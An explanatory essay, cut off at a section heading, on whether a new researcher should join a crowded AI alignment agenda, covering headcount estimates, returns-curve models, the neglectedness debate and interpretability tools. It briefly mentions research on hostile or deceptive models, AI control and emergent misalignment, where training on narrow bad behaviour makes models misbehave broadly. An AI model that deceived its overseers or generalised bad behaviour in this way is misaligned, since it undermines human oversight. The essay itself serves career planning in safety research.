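# When joining a crowded alignment agenda is still the right choice

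## What a crowded alignment agenda is, and how many people work on the main ones

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, including when those systems become more capable than the people overseeing them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes two lines of defence. Developers can train the model to be aligned, for instance by giving the people who judge its answers better ways to check them. They can also use monitoring and access controls to limit the damage if the training fails.

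Researchers divide alignment work into agendas, which are lines of research with a shared problem, shared methods and a stated account of how they would make AI safer. Some agendas belong to a single team with a recognised leader, while others are mainly a label that outsiders apply to several hundred people. An agenda is crowded when it has many researchers relative to the number of open questions that another person could usefully take up. An agenda with eighty researchers and three hundred such questions may therefore be less crowded than one with six researchers and two questions.

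People choosing what to work on often hear advice to avoid crowded agendas. This advice rests on the neglectedness heuristic, the rule of thumb that an extra person contributes more to a problem when fewer people are working on it. The usual reason given is diminishing returns, meaning that each new researcher adds less than the one before because earlier researchers have taken the most promising questions.

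The heuristic is about marginal value, which is what one more researcher adds to an agenda's results. Average value is the agenda's total results divided by its number of researchers. Suppose ten researchers in one agenda produce 40 useful results a year, and an eleventh would bring the total to 43. The average value is 4 and the marginal value is 3. In another agenda, two researchers produce 4 results a year and a third would bring the total to 5, so the average value is 2 and the marginal value is 1. If the results are of equal worth, a newcomer adds three times as much in the larger agenda, even though returns there have already begun to diminish. Headcounts alone would favor the smaller agenda, but most people still start with them because they are the only part of the calculation that anybody publishes.

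### Sparse autoencoder research

Mechanistic interpretability is one of the most heavily staffed and best documented agendas. Its researchers study the computations inside a neural network to explain the network's behaviour. When a language model processes a word, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. Reading the list directly rarely helps, because a single position in it is usually involved in representing many unrelated concepts.

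To get around this, researchers train a small second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on recorded activations. It converts each list into a much longer one in which nearly every entry is zero, then rebuilds the original list from the few nonzero entries. The training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalises active entries. Researchers then look at the passages of text that activate a given entry. If the passages share something, such as a mention of a city or a piece of faulty computer code, they treat the entry as a "feature" that stands for that concept. They hope to find the features that go with deception or other misbehaviour and watch for them. Researchers disagree about how far SAEs have fulfilled that hope.

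### The published headcounts

The most detailed count by agenda is *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), by the consultancy Arb Research. It covers the twelve months to the end of November 2025 and sorts about 800 links to papers, posts and organisations into roughly 70 agendas. For most agendas, it also estimates the number of full-time equivalents (FTEs), so two people who each work half-time on an agenda count as one.

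The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety has a companion website with a page for each agenda. Two of the table's rows come from its 2025 pages *Pragmatic interpretability* and *Weak-to-strong generalization*. The review calls work on SAEs and closely related methods "sparse coding".

| Agenda | What its researchers do | Estimated FTEs | Listed outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative alignment | Adjust a model's behaviour by optimising its outputs | over 500 "in some sense" | split over several entries |
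| Reverse engineering | Work out the algorithms inside a network | 100–200 | 33 |
| Safeguards | Build filters and monitors around a finished model | 100+ | 6 |
| Sparse coding | Split activations into features, mostly with SAEs | 50–100 | 44 |
| Pragmatic interpretability | Apply simple interpretability tools to concrete safety problems | 30–60 | 3 |
| Control | Get useful work from a model that may be hostile | 5–50 | 22 |
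| Weak-to-strong generalization | Use weaker models to supervise stronger ones | 2–20 | 4 |
| Hyperstition studies | Study how stories about AI in the training data shape a model's behaviour | 1–10 | 4 |

Most of the 500 people in the largest figure are on post-training teams at AI companies, which turn raw language models into usable products. Much of their work would continue even if nobody worried about alignment, so whether they belong in the count depends on what the reader means by alignment. The ranges are also wide. For control, weak-to-strong generalization and hyperstition studies, the upper estimate is ten times the lower one. On these figures, control might have anywhere from a twentieth to half as many people as sparse coding. Anyone whose choice depends on the difference would benefit from working it through at both ends of the range.

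Arb Research acknowledges that the work is rough. The team spent only about two hours on each entry, did not specialise in most of the subjects and used only public information, which hides any company group that publishes little. According to the Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Methodology*, software and a language model collected and pre-sorted the links before the team went through them by hand, and the team then asked 50 safety researchers for a quick check. After publication, a commenter from AE Studio pointed out errors in the entry on "neglected approaches", which covers the company. The three outputs listed had correct links but titles that matched no real paper, and a listed critique did not exist. The entry now has real titles. A wrong title does not change a headcount, and readers can catch it by following the link, but no one can check an FTE range that way.

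A separate count from September 2025 listed 70 groups that do technical AI safety research. Its compiler looked at each one's staff page, LinkedIn presence and publications, then estimated the group's size by intuition. The active groups totalled 620 FTEs, and the curve that best fitted the years since 2010 rose by 21% a year. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety also puts the field's growth at around 20% a year, though I would not give the agreement much weight.

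The fitted curve counts every organisation at its present size from its founding onward, which overstates the early totals and therefore understates the growth.

The two headcounts also differ on the size of the field. The lowest estimates for the four largest agendas in the table add up to 750, more than the organisation count's total of 620 for all of technical AI safety. Most of the gap comes from the companies. The organisation count includes 15 people at OpenAI, 30 at Google DeepMind and 40 at Anthropic, and leaves out the post-training teams.

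Several researchers objected that the count of 620 covers only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations, and leaves out academics and others who do the same work under another name. One of them, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, put the center's technical staff at about 18, where the list had 10. Another noticed that the compiler's figures for past years had gone up with each revision, and inferred that the true current total was 50 to 100% higher, or between 930 and 1,240 people. The compiler accepted the main objection.

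A 2026 project used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted at the three main machine learning conferences since 2019, based on their titles and abstracts. It classed 2,328 of them as AI safety. The project could search the full text of 954 of the 2026 safety papers for links to known safety organisations and funders, and it confirmed a link in 150. The search misses some connections, but even so, most published safety research now seems to come from people you wouldn't find through a list of safety organisations.

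No comparable headcount for 2026 has appeared, and a survey of the field's hiring needs from that spring still listed a reliable one as missing data. In a Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Parmy Olson (2026) roughly estimated that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. That gives a fair sense of the field's size but doesn't help anyone choose between agendas.

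### Counting the right thing

Even if the estimate of 50 to 100 FTEs for sparse coding is correct, a newcomer will work on a particular question within it, and what she adds depends mostly on who else is working on that question.

The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Sparse Coding* page lists 43 outputs and their authors. Judging by their titles, six concern models that handle images or video, and only two are chiefly about whether SAEs find consistent features across training runs. The six have 33 different authors. The two have ten, several of whom also worked on other SAE papers in the list, so the full-time effort behind the consistency question was probably well under ten people, in an agenda with perhaps 75.

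Hyperstition studies, by contrast, has only one to ten people, but at least three of the outputs that Arb Research lists there address nearly the same question: whether training a model on text about misbehaving AI makes the model misbehave. By this crude count of titles, the main question in one of the smallest agendas in the review was more crowded than the consistency question in one of the largest. Titles are a poor guide to a paper's contents and don't cover work in progress, so it also helps to ask people who have published on a question what they are doing next.

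Papers are easy to count, but their number can be a poor guide to how many people work on an agenda. In the table, sparse coding has between 0.4 and 0.9 listed outputs per FTE, while safeguards has at most 0.06. Ranked by output, safeguards would sit next to weak-to-strong generalization, which has at most a fifth as many people. A likely reason is that much safeguards work goes into company products and never becomes a paper. Counts also depend on which venues are searched. The conference project found nine papers on control in eight years of proceedings, while Arb Research, which also reads preprints and blog posts, listed 22 outputs on control from a single year.

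Author lists are also a misleading guide to how many people work on an agenda. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind is an author of 12 of the 43 sparse coding outputs, and Nora Belrose, another interpretability researcher, is an author of five others, so two people contributed to 17 of the 43. Pragmatic interpretability has only three listed outputs, but one of them has 35 authors, 13 of whom also appear on *Circuit Tracing*, a paper in the sparse coding list. Adding up names across the two agendas counts those 13 people twice, because the review allows the same people and papers to appear under several headings.

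The last common mistake is to count only the people working on an agenda today. Someone who starts now may need a year to produce a first solid result, so what matters is how many others will be working on the question by then. If sparse coding has 75 FTEs and grows at the field's rate of 21% a year, it will have about 91 in a year and 110 in two. But individual agendas do not grow at the field's rate. Arb Research describes emergent misalignment, the finding that training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in general, as a new agenda that quickly drew a stream of work. Its review already lists 10 to 50 FTEs and 17 outputs for it. People also leave agendas. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it was giving SAE research a lower priority, so a newcomer who avoided SAEs that spring because of the headcount was relying on a number that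 was about to change.

Most new researchers arrive through fellowships, in which a newcomer does research under a mentor for some weeks or months. The spring 2026 hiring survey projects that technical research fellowships will turn out 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026. That is more than three times the 620 people in the organisation count, and at 21% growth those organisations would add only about 130 people a year. MATS, one of the best-known programmes, reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety. If that held for every programme, 1,600 to 2,000 people would join the field this year. It probably doesn't, since many other programmes are shorter, remote or less selective, and some people attend more than one. But even if only a quarter of 2,000 fellows joined, that would be 500 people, nearly four times what the growth rate implies. Either the organisation count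 misses most of the places where fellows end up, or a large share of fellows never find full-time research work.

Fellows are spread unevenly over the agendas because they tend to work on what their mentors work on, at least at first. Many programmes publish their mentors and projects before the fellows start, and those lists are probably the best public evidence of which agendas next year's researchers will work on. Ten new fellows on a question that had two people last year will change a newcomer's prospects there far more than 20% growth in the field as a whole.

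## Estimating marginal rather than average value

Suppose a newcomer knows that one agenda has 75 researchers and another, equally promising, has five. To work out where she would add more, she also needs a returns curve, which describes how an agenda's total value changes as researchers join. Nobody seems to have measured one for an alignment agenda, so people borrow one from theory or from other fields. Depending on which of the curves below she uses, she might add 15 times as much value in the small agenda as in the large one, four times as much, or less than half as much.

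In the formulas, V is an agenda's total value, n is its number of researchers and k measures how promising it is. An agenda has a high k if its results matter a lot or are easy to get.

### Logarithmic returns

The most common assumption is that the total value of an agenda with n researchers is V = k ln n, where k is a constant and ln is the natural logarithm. Every doubling of the headcount then adds the same amount of value, so going from 50 researchers to 100 adds only as much as going from five to ten. One more researcher adds roughly k/n, the slope of the curve. The average value per researcher is (k ln n)/n, which is larger by a factor of ln n. For an agenda of 100 people that factor is 4.6, so a newcomer who expected to add as much as the average researcher would overestimate her contribution by a factor of 4.6.

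Her contribution also depends on her personal fit, meaning how productive she would be compared with the agenda's typical entrant. If f stands for fit, she adds about fk/n. She therefore does better in a crowded agenda A than in a small agenda B when

(f_A × k_A) / (f_B × k_B) > n_A / n_B

With 75 researchers against five, the right-hand side is 15. If her training makes her three times as good a fit for the crowded agenda, that agenda still has to be more than five times as promising as the other one. The threshold is uncertain because the headcounts are. By Arb Research's estimates, sparse coding could have anywhere from 5 to 100 times as many people as hyperstition studies.

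Owen Cotton-Barratt published a theoretical argument for this curve on the website of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. He imagines an area with many separate problems whose difficulties range over several orders of magnitude, with about as many taking 10 to 100 units of work as taking 1 to 10. He also assumes that harder problems are not systematically more valuable. If researchers solve the easiest problems first, each new tier takes ten times as much work as the last and yields about the same benefit. Each tenfold increase in total effort therefore adds roughly the same benefit, which makes the returns logarithmic.

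Researchers rarely know in advance which problems are easy, so Cotton-Barratt also modelled the opposite extreme, in which they know nothing about difficulty and work on every problem at once. He took 100 equally valuable problems, each 5% harder than the last. As total effort rose from 1,000 units to 2,000, the value of an extra unit of work fell by a factor of 1.4, compared with a factor of 2 under logarithmic returns. With 200 problems, it fell by a factor of 1.9. Returns therefore diminish a little more slowly when researchers don't know which problems are easy, but follow the same general shape.

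Some evidence from real fields fits logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt cites the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, who argued in 1978 that first-rate scientific discoveries arrive at a steady pace while the resources behind them grow exponentially. New drug approvals in the United States show the same pattern, although Cotton-Barratt accepts that the exhaustion of easy targets may not be the whole reason. He expects the logarithmic rule to fail at the very beginning and end of a field, and it also fails when one discovery is worth far more than all the others. Both exceptions could apply to alignment, which is young and might depend on a single breakthrough.

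His argument concerns all the work ever done in an area, whereas V = k ln n uses the current headcount. The difference matters little for agendas with similar histories, but it matters for a new one such as emergent misalignment. Thirty people who began a year ago have put in about 30 researcher-years, while thirty people in a ten-year-old agenda may have put in 300. If the two are equally promising, an extra year of work now adds ten times as much in the new one. Anyone estimating marginal value from publications should likewise look at the past year's useful results per researcher rather than the agenda's whole record, because she will be working, as last year's researchers did, on the questions that earlier people left.

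### Power-law returns

Cotton-Barratt also mentions a study by Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors in a field with its total number of contributors. The number of first-rate contributors grew with the logarithm of the total in mature fields, but with the square root of the total in young ones. Counting good researchers is a rough way to measure progress, as Cotton-Barratt points out, but returns diminish much more slowly under a square root than under a logarithm.

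The general form is V = k n^a, where V is the agenda's total value, n is the number of researchers, and k and a are constants. A square root is the case a = 0.5. The next researcher adds a times the average value per researcher, whatever the size of the agenda, so she adds half the average if a is 0.5 and more than the average if a is above 1, when returns are increasing. With square-root returns, ten times as many people cut her marginal value by a factor of 3.2, compared with a factor of ten under logarithmic returns.

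When two agendas have the same a, only the right-hand side of the break-even rule changes, becoming the ratio of their headcounts raised to the power 1 − a. The table gives the combined advantage in promise and fit that the crowded agenda needs to break even.

| Returns curve | Twice the people | Ten times the people | Fifty times the people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 2 | 10 | 50 |
| Power, a = 0.5 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 7.1 |
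| Power, a = 0.625 | 1.3 | 2.4 | 4.3 |

The last row comes from philanthropy. According to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the funder Open Philanthropy assumed in 2021 that the marginal value of money given to the charity evaluator GiveWell is proportional to the amount given to the power −0.375, which corresponds to a = 0.625. For its own grants, Open Philanthropy tends to assume logarithmic returns. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Selecting the appropriate model for diminishing returns* (2017) takes the view that returns usually diminish less steeply than people think. None of this is about researchers, so 0.625 should not be treated as an estimate for alignment. But informed people disagree about the exponent, and at a tenfold difference in headcount, the threshold is 10 under logarithmic returns and about 2 under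 a = 0.625.

An agenda's history can give a crude estimate of a. If the headcount doubled while useful output per year rose by 40%, a is ln 1.4 divided by ln 2, or about 0.5. The estimate will be too high if better AI models or more computing power also raised output, and too low if the new people had not had time to finish anything.

### S-shaped returns

Both curves above, with a below 1, make the first researcher the most valuable. But some agendas may have a critical mass, a size below which each person gets much less done, for example because nobody has yet built the tools they need. A simple curve for this case is V = n² / (n² + h²). V starts at 0 and approaches 1, so we can treat it as the chance that the agenda achieves its aim. It reaches one half when the headcount equals h.

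If h = 60, the slope is 0.0027 at five researchers, 0.0053 at ten and 0.0039 at 100. The next person therefore adds more to an agenda of 100 than to one of five, but less than to one of ten. Below about seven researchers, an agenda is too small for one more person to add as much as they would to the agenda of 100.

Marginal value peaks at about 35 researchers, while average value keeps rising until 60, which makes the average an especially poor guide. The average is 0.0074 in the crowded agenda of 100 and 0.0027 in the agenda of ten, so anyone comparing output per head would pick the crowded agenda, although she would add more in the agenda of ten.

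The answer changes again if people can move together. One person joining the agenda of five adds about 0.0030 (slightly more than the slope, because the curve is getting steeper). Ten people joining at once raise V from 0.007 to 0.059, or 0.0052 each, whereas they would add only 0.0035 each to the crowd of 100. A person moving alone should therefore join the crowd, but ten people moving together should join the small agenda. *Concave and convex altruism*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this general point about increasing returns. If people each pick the best marginal option, they will end up well distributed without talking to one another when returns diminish, but they can leave a good project unstarted when returns increase, because nobody wants to be first.

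All of these figures assume that the newcomer knows h, which she doesn't. Suppose that, for both agendas, she thinks there is a 98% chance that h is 60 and a 2% chance that it is 6. If h is 6, the next person in the agenda of five adds nearly 0.1 and the next person in the crowd adds almost nothing. That small chance is enough to make the agenda of five the better choice. Anyone who argues for joining a crowd because of critical mass therefore needs good evidence that small groups fail at the work in question.

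### The dispute over the neglectedness heuristic

The neglectedness heuristic became popular in effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find the most effective ways of doing good. Much of the argument about it is really about which returns curve applies. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours compares problems by multiplying three factors, which *Against neglectedness*, a critical essay from the movement's forum, sets out as follows:

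- Scale is the good done for each per cent of the problem solved.
- Solvability is the percentage of the problem solved for each per cent increase in resources.
- Neglectedness is the percentage increase in resources from one extra person or dollar.

The formula's intermediate terms cancel, leaving the good done per extra person or dollar, so it is true by definition. It only becomes a shortcut if solvability stays roughly the same however many people are already working on the problem, which requires logarithmic returns. In *Concave and convex altruism*, S is the value of solving the whole problem, and the fraction solved is T times the logarithm of all inputs. The marginal value is then S × T divided by the inputs, so neglectedness is one over the inputs. The essay warns that this neat result comes from choosing a logarithm.

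Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, questions inferring marginal value from headcount. Oesterheld notes that people use "neglected" to mean at least three things: that more resources would let promising work go ahead, that society cares about the problem less than they do, or that few people or dollars are going to it. Only the first is close to marginal value. People tend to use the others because they are easier to measure, but translating them into marginal value requires knowing the shape of the returns curve and its scale, since 75 people are a lot for a narrow question but very few for a problem the size of climate change.

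Another objection is that new causes need groundwork. In *A cause can be too neglected* (2020), the forum member saulius describes looking into issues that almost nobody works on, such as the use of fish as live bait. A newcomer there would have no earlier research to build on, no experienced colleagues and no audience that had heard of the problem. Such a cause is on the flat early part of the S-shaped curve described above. But saulius calls this a minor argument, and says the value of learning whether a new cause is promising can outweigh it.

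One commenter replied that solvability already covers set-up costs, since a small increase in resources solves very little of a brand-new problem. That is correct, but it requires re-estimating solvability at each level of staffing, and someone who does that no longer needs neglectedness as a shortcut. The same commenter also suggested measuring the effect of a realistically sized investment instead of a single extra dollar. For researchers, that would mean asking what a team of five could do in three years. This second suggestion is better because it doesn't reject every project that needs more than one person to get started.

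*Against neglectedness* makes a more radical objection, based on what it calls clustered value problems. These problems, such as developing a vaccine or getting friendly AI right, bring almost no benefit until someone completes the last step. If such a problem takes a fixed amount of work, every hour counts equally and diminishing returns hardly matter.

This is less convincing once we consider time. Suppose a problem needs 600 researcher-years of work, which can be divided freely among people. Ten researchers would take 60 years, and an eleventh would save more than five of them. A hundred researchers would take six years, and one more would save about three weeks. Measured by time saved, returns diminish even faster than on the logarithmic curve. The essay's conclusion is stronger when there is a deadline. If the work is useful only when finished within five years, it needs 120 people.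 An agenda of 100 is 20 short, while an agenda of ten is 110 short. Someone who thinks alignment has such a deadline has a reason to join the agenda that is close to meeting it.

The essay also argues that personal fit can far outweigh any effect of headcount, because a few people doing unusual things often solve a disproportionate share of a problem. It therefore recommends comparing person-cause pairs. 80,000 Hours replied that it already takes fit into account, and that fit can make a hundredfold difference between causes. If returns are logarithmic, that would only just offset a hundredfold difference in headcount, and few newcomers could know before starting that their fit was that good.

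Another suggestion from the same discussion was to calculate a cause's effective resources as the square root of its funding times the square root of its talent. Under this formula, if a cause received four times as much money and no more people, an extra person would add twice as much to effective resources. This is a reason to join a well-funded agenda only if value doesn't rise with the logarithm of effective resources. If it does, funding and talent become separate terms in a sum, and the amount of money doesn't affect how much value one more person adds.

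The critics show that the heuristic can fail, but not that it usually does. In a later reply, 80,000 Hours said that complications like these probably narrow the gap between AI safety and climate change without reversing their order. Donny Feng, in a forum post, expects diminishing returns where benefits are modular and don't depend on one another, as with distributing malaria nets, and increasing returns where early work makes later work more effective. Alignment research contains both. Ten separate tests of whether SAE features stay the same across training runs are fairly modular, while a shared method for training SAEs is not. Broi's *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change* also criticises the movement's reliance on diminishing returns, because of what it implies for efforts to change large institutions.

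### How many researchers each agenda should have

So far, we have considered one newcomer's choice while holding the other researchers' choices fixed. Philosophers of science have also studied how a whole community should divide its work. *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (Kitcher, 1990) imagines chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can use X-ray crystallography or build models by guesswork, and everyone agrees that crystallography gives an individual the better chance. All of them sensibly choose it, and they are still working on the problem. The community would have done better to have some of them build models, in case crystallography never worked.

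Kitcher gives each method a chance of success p(1 − e^(−cn)). Here p is the chance it would have with unlimited people, and c is how quickly extra people bring it towards that limit. If N researchers divide themselves between two methods, the first should get

n = (cN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2c

Suppose 60 researchers are divided between two agendas whose chances of success with n researchers are 0.8(1 − e^(−n/20)) and 0.4(1 − e^(−n/20)). Kitcher assumes that only one of his methods can work, so the limits of their success chances must add up to less than 1. Two agendas with separate aims can both succeed, so the sum of their chances is the expected number of successes, and the formula still gives the split that maximizes it. The best split is about 37 and 23, with an expected 0.95 successes, compared with 0.76 if all 60 join the better agenda.

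People don't necessarily divide themselves that way. Suppose each researcher wants as much credit as possible and the members of a successful agenda share the credit equally. Researchers will keep moving until both agendas have the same average value, measured as the chance of success per person, which happens at about 48 and 12. The marginal values are then far apart, with a newcomer adding three times as much to the agenda of 12 as to the agenda of 48. The more promising agenda should have more people, but 48 is too many. If the split were 30 and 30, a newcomer would add twice as much to the more promising agenda as to the other.

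This result depends on how much a second success is worth. If one success is enough, the aim is to maximise the chance that at least one agenda works. If the two also succeed or fail independently, the best split is about 48 and 12, almost exactly where the credit-seekers settle. So before deciding that a popular agenda is too large, a newcomer should ask whether the smaller agenda's work would still be worth doing if the popular one succeeded. For example, a method for reading a model's intentions and a method for containing a hostile model might each be valuable even if the other worked.

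The size of the field matters too. With the same two agendas, a field should divide only if it has more than 13 researchers; otherwise everyone should work on the better agenda. Kitcher also considers methods whose chance of success follows an S-shaped curve as more researchers join. The best division then depends on the share of the workforce that each method needs to reach its full potential. The community should split if each method needs less than half of the workforce, and everyone should work on the better method if each needs all of it or more.

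In *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), Michael Strevens asks whether the way science gives out credit leads researchers to divide themselves well among projects. The priority rule gives all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first. Strevens argues that it is especially good at producing an efficient division when later successes bring society little extra benefit. This fits the example above, in which the credit-seekers came close to the best split when one success was enough. Strevens compares the priority rule with a scheme he calls Marge, which rewards people in proportion to how much they raise their project's chance of success.

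Kitcher's and Strevens's models both assume that researchers know how many others are working on each project. *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor* (Muldoon and Weisberg, 2011) removed that assumption in a simulation of the Marge scheme. The simulation placed 500 scientists at random on a surface where distance represented how well people communicate, and each scientist could see only the choices of others within a certain radius. The two projects offered the same reward and the same maximum chance of success, but one needed more people to reach it. When everyone could see everyone else, which takes a radius of about 24 units, most chose the harder project, as they should have in a community of that size. At 12 units or fewer, most chose the easier one, and below seven, nobody worked on the harder one.

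The likely reason is that each scientist could see only a handful of colleagues and acted as if those colleagues were the whole field. In a small field, the easier project is the right choice. Alignment researchers are in a similar position because published headcounts are rough. Someone who has heard of only five people working on an approachable question may be one of fifty newcomers thinking the same thing.

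### Parallel projects and races for big problems

Headcounts also don't show how much the projects in an agenda differ. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, point out that parallel work on one problem need not be wasteful, because any single project may fail. The benefit of parallel work depends on how closely the projects' chances of failure are linked. If two teams each have a 50% chance of solving a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 75% if their approaches are independent, but only 50% if they use the same approach and succeed or fail together.

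Two teams competing for the same prize have too little reason to choose different approaches. Suppose that each approach has a 50% chance of success, and that a team gets the whole prize if it alone succeeds and half if both do. Each team can expect 25% of the prize if their approaches are identical and 37.5% if they are independent. A team that makes the effort to try something different therefore gets only half of the benefit, and its rival gets the other half without any effort. Dasgupta and Maskin show in a more general model that competition for a winner-takes-all prize makes research projects too similar. Their model leaves out the value of independently confirming a result.

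A newcomer to a crowded agenda can add more than the number of people already working on it would lead you to expect, if her approach would fail for different reasons from theirs. Suppose twenty people are looking for deception in a model's activations, all using sparse autoencoders. A 21st person using another method might contribute more than the second person on a less crowded question who copies the first person's approach. Dasgupta and Maskin allow one exception, which is that everyone should pursue a single project if returns increase steeply enough with scale.

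*Why Scientists Chase Big Problems* (Bergstrom, Foster and Song, 2016) models the decision to enter a race. Entering has a fixed cost for each scientist and takes her away from her usual work. Her chance of winning is her share of the entrants' combined "scientific capital", which covers both ability and resources. In the paper's example, the linguists Alice, Bob and Carol have scientific capital of 10, 5 and 4, and can try to decode an ancient inscription. The prize is worth 20 and entry costs 4. Subtracting the cost of neglecting other work leaves the entrants an expected 15 to share. If only Alice and Bob enter, they can expect to gain 6 and 1 respectively after entry costs. If Carol joined them, her expected share would be 3.2, less than her entry cost, so she stays out.

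Carol's calculation doesn't depend on when the answer arrives. The expected time to a solution, in the model's units, is 0.33 with Alice and Bob alone and 0.26 with Carol, about a fifth less. If an early answer is worth a great deal to everyone else, she should enter even though the race is bad for her career. If time hardly matters, one more entrant mostly takes credit that others would have had, and entry can look attractive to people who add very little. So races among ambitious scientists can have too few entrants as well as too many. Bergstrom and colleagues also find that publishing partial results doesn't always bring a solution sooner, because some people leave once they have the credit for the easy stages.

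Someone who wants to make AI safer should leave personal reward out of her first estimate of marginal value. Working on a fashionable question may get her a publication and a job even if she adds almost nothing to it. She may contribute much more, for less personal reward, by working on an unfashionable part of the same agenda, such as the difficult last stage of a problem whose easy stages are already published.

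### Whether popularity is evidence of tractability

If returns are logarithmic and other researchers choose well, an agenda's popularity only cancels the penalty for crowding. This limits the common argument that a popular agenda is worth joining because its researchers must have had good reasons for choosing it. Suppose that other researchers share the newcomer's aims, know a lot about each agenda and always go where they would add most. They will keep moving until k/n is the same everywhere, so an agenda with 15 times as many people will be 15 times as promising. Apart from differences in fit, the newcomer will then add the same amount in either one. Popularity becomes a positive reason to join only if returns are increasing or if others know about opportunities in the agenda that they have not yet been able to take up.

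The usual reply is that people search where progress is easy to see. Alignment researchers who discuss the popularity of mechanistic interpretability often point out that its projects are well defined, its experiments give quick feedback and its skills carry over to well-paid jobs in machine learning. If attractions like these triple the number of people in an agenda, k/n there is a third of what it is elsewhere. But quick feedback also makes an agenda more productive, because researchers who can see whether an idea is working abandon bad ones sooner.

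In Muldoon and Weisberg's simulation, the project that drew the crowd was the easier one, so its popularity was sound evidence of tractability. It was still the wrong project for the next person to join, because it needed far fewer than 500 people. Tractability raises k, but a newcomer's contribution depends on k/n.

It helps to ask how many of the people working on an agenda chose it independently. If ten fellows took up their mentor's topic, their choices are closer to one independent judgment than to ten. Choices by experienced people who could easily have done something else are stronger evidence. Google DeepMind's decision to deprioritize SAE research was better evidence about the agenda than the number of people still working on it.

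A newcomer can also check why others say they joined an agenda. Some joined because they found a result convincing, and she can read that result herself. Others joined because a team was hiring or a course had taught them the method, which is little evidence that the agenda needs one more person. A field can also benefit from having some members who ignore the crowd. In another simulation, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009), in *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, found that "mavericks" spurred "followers" to produce more, and that a mixture of the two was ideal in many areas of research.

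## Shared tools and critical mass

The people already working on an agenda take its easiest questions, but they also write software, agree on tests and read one another's work. A newcomer can benefit from much of this from her first day. In interpretability, most of the tools are public, so we can see how much they offset the penalty for crowding.

### Work that a newcomer can skip

To find where a language model represents that a statement is false, a newcomer has to run the model, record activations at chosen points inside it, change some of them and see how the output changes. TransformerLens, an open-source library, gives those points standard names, so she can do this in a few lines of code and reuse most of that code on other models instead of writing separate code for each one.

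Until version 3.0 was released in April 2026, supporting a new type of model in TransformerLens meant rewriting it inside the library. Larson (2026) explains in *TransformerLens 3.0* that support for new models lagged behind the field, and that any mismatch between the rewritten model and the original could cause bugs. Version 3.0 wraps the original model in an adapter instead. It supports 48 model designs and about 9,000 models, while version 2.0 started with roughly two dozen model families. At its release, version 3.0 could not yet spread a large model over several processors.

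Hardware is a bigger obstacle than code for the largest open models. At two bytes each, the 405 billion parameters of Llama 3.1 405B fill about 810 gigabytes. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Prakash and colleagues, 2024) introduced a library, nnsight, and a service, the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), that together get around this obstacle. NDIF keeps large models running and shares them among researchers, who send it experiments written with nnsight. The project's home page, *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI*, lists Llama 3.1 405B among the available models. Users can move an experiment from their own computer to NDIF by adding an access key and changing one setting.

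If she wants to use sparse autoencoders, she can also download trained ones. In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a set of tools for its Gemma 2 models. Its successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), covers every layer of every Gemma 3 model, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. To make it, the team stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion parameters, far more than any newcomer or most university groups could manage.

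The website Neuronpedia shows the passages of text that activate each feature, along with a suggested label. Before it existed, SAEs and their data were in different places and in very different formats, according to *Announcing Neuronpedia*. In January 2026 the site had pages for more than 64 million features from ten Gemma 3 models (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026, *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*), though the team had not finished uploading some of them. The site is still growing, but its recent additions are less about SAEs. In July it added pages for the Jacobian lens, a newer method for showing which concepts a model is using at a given step.

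A newcomer can use any of these tools without working on a crowded question. Someone studying a neglected question about Gemma's internals can download the same software and SAEs as everyone else. Public tools are therefore a reason to work near a crowded agenda, where the tools apply, but only a weak reason to join it.

### Common tests

Benchmarks are more useful to people inside the agenda. Before SAEBench, most papers proposing a better SAE mainly reported how accurately it rebuilt activations for a given number of active entries. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues argue that small gains on that measure don't necessarily make an SAE more useful (*SAEBench*, 2025). They combined eight measures in one package, which a single script can run in an hour or two per SAE, and trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs for comparison. Without the package, a newcomer proposing another design would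 have to write the tests and retrain her competitors' SAEs, and readers would still wonder whether the comparison was fair.

A shared test can also mislead everyone who uses it. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) audited six of the evaluations in the current version of SAEBench, which he had helped write. He ran each one five times on the same SAE, so any difference between the scores was noise. The Targeted Probe Perturbation evaluation checks whether deleting the features for one concept leaves related concepts intact. With 50 features deleted, the average score was 0.094, and Chanin calculated that the scores of two SAEs tested once each would need to differ by at least 0.083 to be distinguishable from noise.

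In some settings, scores on this test and a related one, Spurious Correlation Removal, got worse as an SAE received more training. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using both. The most reliable evaluation, sae-probes, uses 113 datasets, up from five in the older version, but even it could not reliably distinguish variants of a single design. When Chanin trained four such variants three times each, on several measures a different variant scored best each time, so anyone who chose between similar SAEs based on one run may have been choosing at random.

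The audit depended heavily on earlier work by other researchers in the agenda. Chanin used the SAEBench code, SAEs from Gemma Scope, and a set of artificial activations whose true features are known. A researcher in an agenda with five people would have had to make all three first, and would probably have had no benchmark to audit.

### Specialists and readers

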